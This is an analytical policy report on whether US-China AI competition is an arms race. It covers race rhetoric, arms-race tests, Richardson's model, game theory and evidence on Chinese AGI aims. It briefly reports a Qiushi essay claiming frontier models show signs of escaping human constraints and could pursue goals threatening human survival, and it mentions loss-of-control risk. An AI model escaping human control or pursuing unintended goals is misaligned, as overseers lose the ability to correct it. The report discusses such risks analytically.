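# Is the US-China AI race an arms race, and which Chinese AI threats should US policymakers put first?

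## The decisions at stake and how the race idea reached Washington

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments regard the technology as a source of economic and military strength. American officials often describe the rivalry between the two countries as a race that the United States must win. They have used that description to justify restrictions on chip sales to China, more military spending on AI and lighter regulation of American developers. Critics reply that calling the rivalry a race misrepresents Chinese policy and makes it harder for the two governments to deal with shared dangers.

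US policymakers must decide what kind of competition they are in, because an arms race, in which each side builds up military power in response to the other, needs different handling from a contest over markets. They must also decide which threats from Chinese AI to deal with first, since staff who pursue chip smugglers cannot spend the same hours on hackers. Some of these threats exist now, while others depend on systems that nobody has built yet.

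Policymakers must also decide which domestic rules to keep while competing. That June, Fortune (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had signed an order letting the federal government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge.

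The answers depend on one another. Someone convinced that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI will dominate all the others has effectively made all three decisions.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers need a great deal of computing power, or compute, to build one, and more to run it for users. Most of this compute comes from specialised chips. Compute attracts policymakers because chips are physical, so customs officers can stop them at a border in a way they can't stop ideas.

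Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall once they are published. Adoption is the spread of AI through an economy, a government or an army, as distinct from inventing better models. A country can lead in one and trail in the other, so there is often no single answer to which country is ahead.

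Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. People disagree about how to test for either, and about how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had already told a technology summit in July 2025 that he could not stand the word "artificial", the Washington Examiner reported.

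The new label, "super intelligence", covers exactly what "AI" did, because the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, such as a program that recommends films. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), advised clients that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged. That may change, since Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

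Usage remains mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State Department web page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". The safest course is to read the two capitalised words in a federal document as "AI", and to keep the single lower-case word for systems far beyond human ability. Around the start of December 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, a demand that would cover all AI, including spam filters, if read in the administration's sense.

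### Who decides what

| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce | Which goods, software and services need an export licence, through its Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | How to test models for security risks, with developers that agree to it, and which voluntary standards to propose; it sits within Commerce's standards institute, NIST |
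| US Department of Defense | Which AI the armed forces buy, and how they may use it |
| US Congress | Statutes, budgets, and what agencies must report |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | China's economic plans, including where to push AI investment and adoption |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Which AI services may reach the Chinese public, and what content they may produce |
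| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | Which AI China's armed forces develop and field |

Since September 2025, the Department of Defense has also used the title Department of War, under an order the White House described in *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025).

American authority over trade with China is split among several departments. Commerce licenses exports, the Treasury runs financial sanctions, and an office in the State Department works on export controls with other governments. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposes putting these offices in one agency, citing China's persistent evasion of export controls and sanctions.

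Congress can also require agencies to gather information. One Senate proposal for the 2027 defence bill, listed by the group With Honor (2026), would add China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The proposal came more than a year after the USCC had urged Congress to fund a race to AGI.

China's State Council, the government's cabinet, issues national plans, and the ministries turn them into targets. The PLA answers instead to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, so an understanding with a civilian ministry does not commit the armed forces.

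### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

American fears of losing an AI race date from July 2017, when China's State Council released a national AI development plan. The plan aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, when the core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan (*China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’*, DigiChina translation, 2017).

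Foreign readers could interpret the plan in more than one way. Its drafters described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and wanted it to strengthen national defence. They also wrote at length about ageing, health care and industrial upgrading, and conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Chinese AI also predated the plan. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) noted that the country's technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets.

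In the United States, technology executives began using the idea of a race to further their commercial interests almost at once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by a critic of the idea, gives several early examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly sought billions of dollars from the government, saying that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One of the intelligence officials who heard this later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Such claims may be true, but they need independent evidence because they can help the speaker win contracts or avoid rules.

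The first full official statement of the race idea came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 members led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and said the United States "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". Schmidt and Work recommended $40 billion for federal AI research and wanted the military and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

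The NSCAI commissioners, however, had in mind a long rivalry across many fields, with no finish line. Their *Final Report* expressly denies in its executive summary that the contest resembles the space race to the moon. The commissioners also held that the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade, as Jodi Xu Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

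In October 2022 the Biden administration moved from trying to outpace China in AI to trying to slow it down, by restricting its access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Officials publicly cited China's military modernisation as the reason. Transformer attributes the controls partly to a belief among some officials that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. According to Transformer, three ideas then became popular in policy circles: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep the advantage. Together these ideas gave the race an endpoint, which the NSCAI had not specified.

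The USCC formally recommended that version. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved in November 2024, is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which puts orders for them ahead of others in a supplier's queue.

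*China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in the newsletter Obsolete on the day the report came out, identified two weaknesses in the proposal. The first concerns the evidence. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The second concerns the goal. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task. The first half of that definition describes AGI, but the second is close to superintelligence, and the people running a crash programme would need to know which of the two they were building.

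Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, later defended it on different grounds. He told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than expected. This is a serious argument for insurance, because intelligence about a secret programme may well arrive too late to be useful. But the same reasoning would justify a crash programme against any rival in any field, and it is not evidence that China has such a programme.

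By the time Kuiken spoke in February 2025, the surprise seemed to have already happened. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step, at a reported training cost of under $6 million. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost roughly $589 billion in market value in one day (Dodge and Hochberg, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026).

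American officials used the event to argue both for fewer AI rules at home and for more trade restrictions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it proved Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, as he had on the day R1 was released. Randall Schriver, the USCC's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was helpful for tightening export controls.

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which contains more than 90 policy actions, under the heading "Winning the Race". In the opening lines, which Asia Times reprinted, the White House says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. Four years earlier the NSCAI had rejected the comparison with the space race.

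The meaning of winning had changed too. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. Sacks said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This does not require AGI, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Sacks also argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Winning was the Biden administration's stated reason for withholding chips from China, and some officials in the next administration gave the same reason for wanting to sell them.

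### Three claims in one word

That reversal was possible because "race" merges three separate claims, and a person can accept one without the others.

American AI developers compete with one another, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. Their interests differ, and so do the policies they ask for in the name of beating China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has called such controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. A company's claim that a policy would help beat China is therefore a poor guide to whether that policy would serve the country.

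A further claim is that the two governments compete. The 2017 plan and the 2025 Action Plan both support this claim, which does not depend on AGI. Dodge and Hochberg, who want the United States to deny China as much AI capability as it can, trace the rivalry to incompatible ideas of how the world should be ordered, with AI as a means of shaping it. They fault the Action Plan for lacking a geopolitical perspective. Still, two governments can compete hard while wanting different things. Transformer quotes a state newspaper article in which the NDRC likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies whose benefits came mostly from wide use. That article alone is not enough to show that the comparison reflects Beijing's actual aims.

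The boldest claim is that the winner gains lasting power. Analysts call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. The first two claims don't establish it. The NSCAI made its whole case for competing with China without saying the race had a finish line, and Sacks used "victory" to mean a large market share, which a rival can win back.

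Yet this third claim supports the most drastic policies, because almost any sacrifice looks acceptable if it prevents permanent subordination. Kuiken's interview with Axios shows how the claim affects the choice of domestic rules. When asked about the worry that humans could lose control of AGI, he granted that there were risks along the way. But his main answer was that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese, which doesn't address whether either government could control it.

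## Deciding whether the competition is an arms race

Two governments can compete hard for decades without being in an arms race. The distinction matters for policy because deterrence, inspection and treaties can calm an arms race but do little for a country that is losing customers to its rival. Since the 1950s, scholars have argued about how to define an arms race, and their definitions provide tests that anyone can apply to AI.

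### Four tests

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic definition of an arms race in *Arms Races* (1958) as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He excluded build-ups that a country undertakes for its own reasons, such as the US Navy's expansion in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently wasn't a response to any other navy. In a true race, each government sets its target according to what the other has, as Britain did for its largest warships.

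The strategist Colin Gray proposed a similar definition in 1971, in which the parties regard each other as adversaries, increase or improve their weapons rapidly, and shape their forces taking account of what the other is doing. Gray admitted at the start of the same article that it is extremely hard to tell decisions aimed at a rival from decisions made for domestic reasons, and that the rival probably can't safely ignore either (the passage appears in Perlego's *The Arms Race*).

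Michael Wallace quantified "rapidly" in 1979. He estimated that military spending normally grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10%, and sometimes as much as 25%, in an arms race. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Wallace's threshold to argue that no AI arms race exists.

Together these definitions give four tests. The rivals must have identified each other, the effort must be military, each side's effort must respond to the other's, and the pace must be abnormal. These tests are rough. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) recounts that Gray decided, 25 years after his first attempt at a definition, that nobody could define the term usefully or separate arms races from other strategic rivalry. A rivalry can also pass some of the tests and fail others, as the AI competition roughly does.

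### What the two countries are doing

The United States and China have clearly identified each other as rivals. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, described the United States and the Soviet Union as "almost desperately attentive" to each other's weapons programmes. The Senate proposal to track China's progress toward AGI in the Pentagon's annual China report shows the same kind of attention. China's 2017 plan called AI a focus of international competition, and a writer at the Nanjing Army Command College was arguing by 2016 that it would change the rules of war. Even Scharre grants that the two countries are arguably comparable powers whose defence policies depend heavily on each other.

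The clearest American evidence of military purpose is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026, in which Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and starts seven projects. One develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to manage battles from campaign planning to strikes. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Two more are closer to office work. One gives three million staff access to commercial models, and the other automates administrative tasks. The PLA also has AI programmes. But the companies at the frontier work mainly for profit and do not build weapons, which CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* cites as a reason to reject the arms race analogy.

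There is much less evidence that each side is responding to the other. Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race", but his memo names no rival country, and he attributes the race to the speed of innovation in America's private sector. His most concrete deadline requires the armed forces to be able to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release, so American developers' release dates set the military's pace, whatever the PLA does. By Huntington's standard, that looks more like modernisation than racing. However, GovCIO's trade-press article *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the memo as partly a response to China's military build-up. That is plausible, and the memo's classified annexes may be more specific.

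A tight link is too strict a test, however. Costlow and colleagues describe two classified American studies of the Cold War, finished in 1973 and 1981. Both found that the superpowers had responded to each other slowly, selectively and in no consistent pattern. Costlow and colleagues, who want a stronger American nuclear force, conclude that policymakers should stop using the term "arms race". The findings could also mean that even the standard example of an arms race involved loose and delayed responses. If so, a few years of ambiguous evidence can't rule out an AI arms race.

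The public figures on the pace of spending are old and cover only the US; China publishes no comparable figure. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget, and calls this nowhere near enough for an arms race. But Wallace's threshold applies to a whole defence budget, and AI was too small a part of this one to move it, because even doubling AI spending in a single year would have raised the total by only 0.7%. If the threshold is applied to AI spending alone, it is too easy to meet. Growth of 10% a year would bring the $5 billion to only about $9 billion by 2026, after inflation, and many new technologies grow faster than that when they start small.

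### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, worked out in 1919 how mutual responses can either settle down or escalate. In his model x and y are the two countries' yearly military spending, and each changes according to an equation:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The term ky is the reaction to the rival's spending. The term −ax is restraint, because arms cost money and voters notice the expense. The constant g is grievance or ambition, which would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms. Raine, Burghes and Borrie (2008), in *Arms Races*, suggest that restraint acts over roughly the lifetime of a national parliament. They also explain that the model needs g because, with only reaction and restraint, two disarmed countries would stay disarmed forever. That fits Canada and the United States but few historical enemies.

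If both countries start from zero, with a = 0.4 and g = 1, their spending is always equal and the equation reduces to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. With k = 0.3, the right-hand side becomes 1 − 0.1x. Spending rises toward x = 10, where the change is zero, and would fall back toward 10 from any higher level. With k = 0.5, the right-hand side becomes 1 + 0.1x, which is always positive and grows with x, so spending has no ceiling.

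| Years elapsed | Each country's spending, k = 0.3 | Each country's spending, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

A small difference in how strongly the countries react therefore separates a stable rivalry from a runaway one, but spending can run away only if both react. If one country reacts at 0.5 and the other at 0.3, spending levels off, but at 90 and 70. If the second country doesn't react at all, spending settles at only 5.6 and 2.5, so the first country wastes some money but doesn't set off a spiral.

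To fit the equations to AI, an analyst would need yearly military AI spending for both countries in comparable prices, preferably over decades, because there are six coefficients to estimate if the countries are allowed to differ. Nobody has published such a series. Software, chips and cloud contracts are spread across many budget lines, and a dollar buys far more AI than it did a few years ago. The analyst would also need to know what each government believed about the other at the time. Huntington notes that in 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

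The hardest problem is that when AI models improve quickly, both governments will buy more AI every year even if neither is watching the other. Their spending would rise together, and a careless analyst would mistake a rising g on both sides for a high k, meaning a strong reaction. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need a measure of commercial progress, or budget documents in which one government cites the other's purchases to justify its own.

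### The security dilemma

Competition can leave both countries worse off even if it doesn't meet every test for an arms race. Scharre thinks military AI competition is better described as a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation where many of the ways one state makes itself safer make others less safe. This is not always bad, since a frightened rival may behave better. It does harm when the rival's response cancels the first state's gain in safety or makes war more dangerous. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered without either army gaining much.

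AI could produce the same result through speed. Robert Work, later one of the NSCAI's leaders, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. An army that fears this has a reason to automate first. Its rival then has to do the same, and both end up with less control over their own weapons and no advantage over each other.

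The other danger is fielding new systems too quickly. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later contributed to a crash, killing 19 service members. He therefore advised governments in 2021 to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", because they might encourage rivals to cut corners. Five years later Hegseth made that claim and listed "test and evaluation" among the blockers to remove. He also told commanders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably pursue its operators' intended goals. He may be right that delay is the greater risk for some office software, but a Chinese planner who reads the memo learns that the Pentagon intends to move fast and tolerate more accidents.

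### Which game are they playing?

Whether an agreement could stop such a contest depends on what each government most wants. Game theorists represent these preferences as payoffs, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In each cell of the two tables below, the first number is the US payoff and the second is China's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is the best outcome:

| | China restrains | China races |
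|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an assurance game, mutual restraint is the best outcome:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The assurance payoffs come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls the game a trust dilemma and applies it to superintelligence. The tables differ only in the payoff for racing alone, but lowering it from 12 to 2 reverses the advice.

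In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Its payoff is 12 rather than 10 if China holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and both end up with 1. Promises won't prevent this, and inspections will only detect cheating. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty that lowers a lone racer's payoff by more than 2.

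In the assurance game, each country wants to do what the other does. If China restrains itself, the United States prefers restraint, which is worth 10 to it, to racing, which is worth 2. The only reason to race is fear that the other country will, so inspection can solve the problem. Inspection needn't be perfect, because restraint can be the better choice even when China will probably race. If p is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine.

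Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low value because they think a race to superintelligence could cause a war, end in loss of control of the system, or give its owners enough power to destroy American democracy. An official who expects to avoid all three would write 12 in the same cell. Much of the disagreement between hawks and advocates of a treaty is about that number. The AI researcher Katja Grace made a more intuitive case for the low estimate in a 2023 essay for *Time*, comparing the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person who sprints for fear that someone else will may drown them all.

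None of this is easy to apply to military AI in general. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect arms control over AI as a whole to fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones. The prisoner's dilemma is also not a safe default assumption. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*, history offers little evidence that all arms races follow that logic, and no single strategy suits every kind.

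### The case against calling it a race

Scharre's broadest objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Its largest benefits may come from civilian use. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7% in Russia, which didn't. Britain and Germany gained military power as a result of this growth.

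He is right about where most of the value lies, but general-purpose technologies have contributed to arms races before. Steam power transformed factories and railways, and according to Huntington, the steam warship and then the ironclad directly intensified the naval rivalry between Britain and France in the 1850s and 1860s. Some AI work can likewise be part of an arms race even if most of it is not.

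Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies are racing each other to AGI but China is not in the race. The companies, they said, use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify racing. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and found that Beijing was focusing mostly on AI adoption. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also judged that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

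This is strong evidence against a crash programme to match an imagined Chinese one. It is weaker evidence about military competition because of Hegseth's 30-day rule. If the Pentagon fields whatever American companies release, the PLA has reason to worry about those companies' progress, even if the companies are thinking only about each other.

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) attack the race metaphor itself in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Like the NSCAI, they see no finish line in AI, and they add that leads shrink quickly because knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. But the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. Makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced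 chipmaking machines have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories and know-how that rivals can't download.

The lack of a finish line doesn't show that there is no arms race. Huntington's thirteen historical cases had none, and he thought such races ended in war, in agreement or when one side gave up. Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future". The lack of a finish line is still a good argument against people who expect one. They believe that once AI can carry out AI research, a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Arbel and Tokson doubt it because hardware and electricity would still limit progress.

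Arbel and Tokson's most worrying argument is that belief in a race can create one. Each government takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent and responds by investing more. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the belief also leads to lighter regulation at home and unenforceable statements of principle internationally.

Costlow and colleagues offer the best counter-evidence, though it concerns nuclear weapons. The American stockpile has shrunk by more than 80% since the fall of the Berlin Wall, yet China has begun rapidly expanding its own. They infer that Beijing acts for internal reasons and would not reciprocate American restraint. The inference is shaky, since the American arsenal remained far larger than China's throughout and the cuts may not have reassured anyone. Still, the example is a good reason not to assume that China will slow down if Washington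 describes the competition differently.

### Why the military competition still matters

Scharre accepts most of these objections and still thinks that the two armed forces are competing in earnest. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person approving each strike, as Arbel and Tokson point out, so no serious military can treat the technology as hypothetical.

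AI is also unusually hard to count. Rivals could at least compare numbers of ships and missiles, even if they often got them wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments may disagree about which of them AI favours, and that both could enter a war expecting to win.

The historical evidence is less clear about how dangerous this is. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), arms races between established rivals are associated with a markedly higher probability of war, and the United States and China are established rivals. The paper leaves open whether they are in a real arms race or just modernising. Huntington found that races over the quality of weapons were less likely to end in war than races over their number, which is somewhat reassuring because AI is mostly about quality. But he generalised from thirteen cases, none of which involved weapons that make decisions.

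### A verdict for each part

| Part of the competition | Main rivals | Military purpose | Response to the rival | Abnormal pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Both armed forces | Yes | Some, hard to measure | Unknown |
| Frontier models | Mainly American companies | Secondary | Mostly to other companies | Yes, with private money |
| Chips | Both governments | Partly | Clear | In industry, not weapons |
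| Wider economy | Both governments and many companies | No | Limited | Not military |

Military AI is already a security dilemma and may be the early stage of an arms race, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it is one. A consistent yearly figure for Pentagon AI spending would be the easiest way to learn more. In the meantime, the United States can compete without giving up weapons testing, since unreliable weapons would do little to counter any rival.

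Companies are competing commercially to build frontier models, and the military is one of their customers. Congress could change that by funding the Manhattan Project for AGI that the USCC proposed, which would make the US government a direct competitor and give Beijing a reason to do the same.

The competition over chips fits neither description well. The American export controls resemble an embargo more than a build-up, but they have produced the clearest case of action and response. Each side can call its own step defensive, since Washington presented the controls as an answer to China's military modernisation, and China's leaders set out to overcome the country's technological chokepoints in a 2024 resolution on reform that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe.

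There is no arms race in the wider economy. A Chinese factory that uses AI well may take customers from an American one, and such gains shift military power over decades, but a more productive hospital or bank in one country doesn't threaten the other. Officials who want lighter rules for AI in those settings should have to show that the benefits exceed the costs, as they would for a drug or a car.

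## Finding out what China is aiming at and how far behind it is

Knowing what Beijing wants from AI, and how close Chinese developers are to achieving it, could settle much of the argument about racing, but both are hard to find out. China's leaders publish their plans but not their private discussions, and estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from three months to nearly a year.

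### Why many specialists think Beijing puts adoption first

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to speed up other industries, and are not trying to achieve AGI. He pointed to the 2017 plan and the newer AI Plus programme, which promotes AI in factories, hospitals, drug discovery, schools and government offices. The latest five-year plan also gives priority to "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines, and a new $138 billion state venture capital fund will invest in it.

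Company spending fits this account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, plans to invest slightly more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

The Party's writing for its own members is similar. In *What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger*, published in the Party theory journal Hongqi Wengao in June 2026, Yang Jianlei wrote that AI is ultimately a new "production tool" and warned that treating it as a kind of mind could lead to strategic mistakes. An article like this is better evidence than a diplomat's speech, because its author is not trying to reassure foreigners. But Yang was one of three scholars the editors had invited to contribute, so he was not announcing policy.

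China may favour adoption because it lacks the chips for anything else, which weakens all this evidence. Chan himself gives the chip shortage as one cause of the country's approach. If the shortage is the reason, Beijing's aims could change as its chip supply improves.

One recent decision suggests that the preference is at least partly real. After Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought it would be decisive, would be very unlikely to restrict its own supply of good chips.

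Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke offered an explanation in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. AI has improved a great deal since then, and those advisers may have changed their minds.

### Evidence that China wants AGI too

Some leading figures in Chinese AI do talk about AGI. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions to the industry's practical outlook. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Chinese developers now openly discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger's impression is that these companies have come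 to expect AGI but not superintelligence.

A founder's ambitions matter, though they are not the state's, because the state could adopt them. If Beijing decided to pursue AGI, it would already have several capable companies to put to work.

Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, make the stronger claim that China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They were responding to articles by Eric Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan, who had praised China for applying AI widely while American companies fixated on AGI. The researchers agreed about the American companies but found that China funds several routes to AGI at once, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and embodied AI.

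Beijing's budget for embodied AI can't show whether its goal is adoption or AGI, because the spending fits both arguments. Chan counts government spending on factory robots as spending on adoption. But several of the senior Chinese scientists whom CSET cites think robots are also the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because a machine that acts in the physical world never runs out of things to learn from.

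Chan and CSET disagree less than they appear to, because Chan describes the aims of Chinese policy while CSET describes some of what the state funds. Governments have funded fusion power research for decades without basing their energy policy on it, and China may be treating AGI the same way.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. The phrase usually means the very rapid progress that could follow once AI can improve itself, although jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

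Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. The wording was probably deliberate, because *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

It is still a single sentence in a long essay. Qing gives more space to deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and the exclusion of poorer countries from AI. Qing also blames unnamed countries' export controls for destroying trust between the great powers, and calls for international governance but not for slower development. Only two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

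The essay is good evidence that people close to the leadership now take the idea of runaway AI seriously, but we can't infer much from it about what they intend to do. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion might want to start one before a rival does, or might want both countries to agree never to start one.

### What a state AGI programme would look like

China already has one crash programme, its drive to make its own chips, that American analysts can compare its AI effort with. Chan describes the drive as "Manhattan Project-like". The five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, especially on semiconductors. The state supports makers of chipmaking equipment, and Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, coordinates the factories. Even secret parts of the drive have leaked, and Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built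 a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, which the Dutch company ASML is barred from selling to China.

A comparable programme for AGI would probably leave similar traces. Analysts could look for a government order that names AGI and sets a target date, state funding for one laboratory's training runs, and a rule giving that laboratory priority access to Huawei's best chips. They could also watch for Chinese companies to stop publishing their models and papers, since a government that thought AGI decisive wouldn't let them give their progress away.

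So far, Chinese AI looks more like a crowded private market than a state programme to build AGI. DeepSeek held its first fundraising round with institutional investors in July 2026, and *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering their questions. In it, Liang reportedly says that DeepSeek has an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considers equal to 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan's chips were probably an older type, but a state AGI programme would be unlikely to leave the country's most famous AI laboratory with fewer domestic chips than a delivery company.

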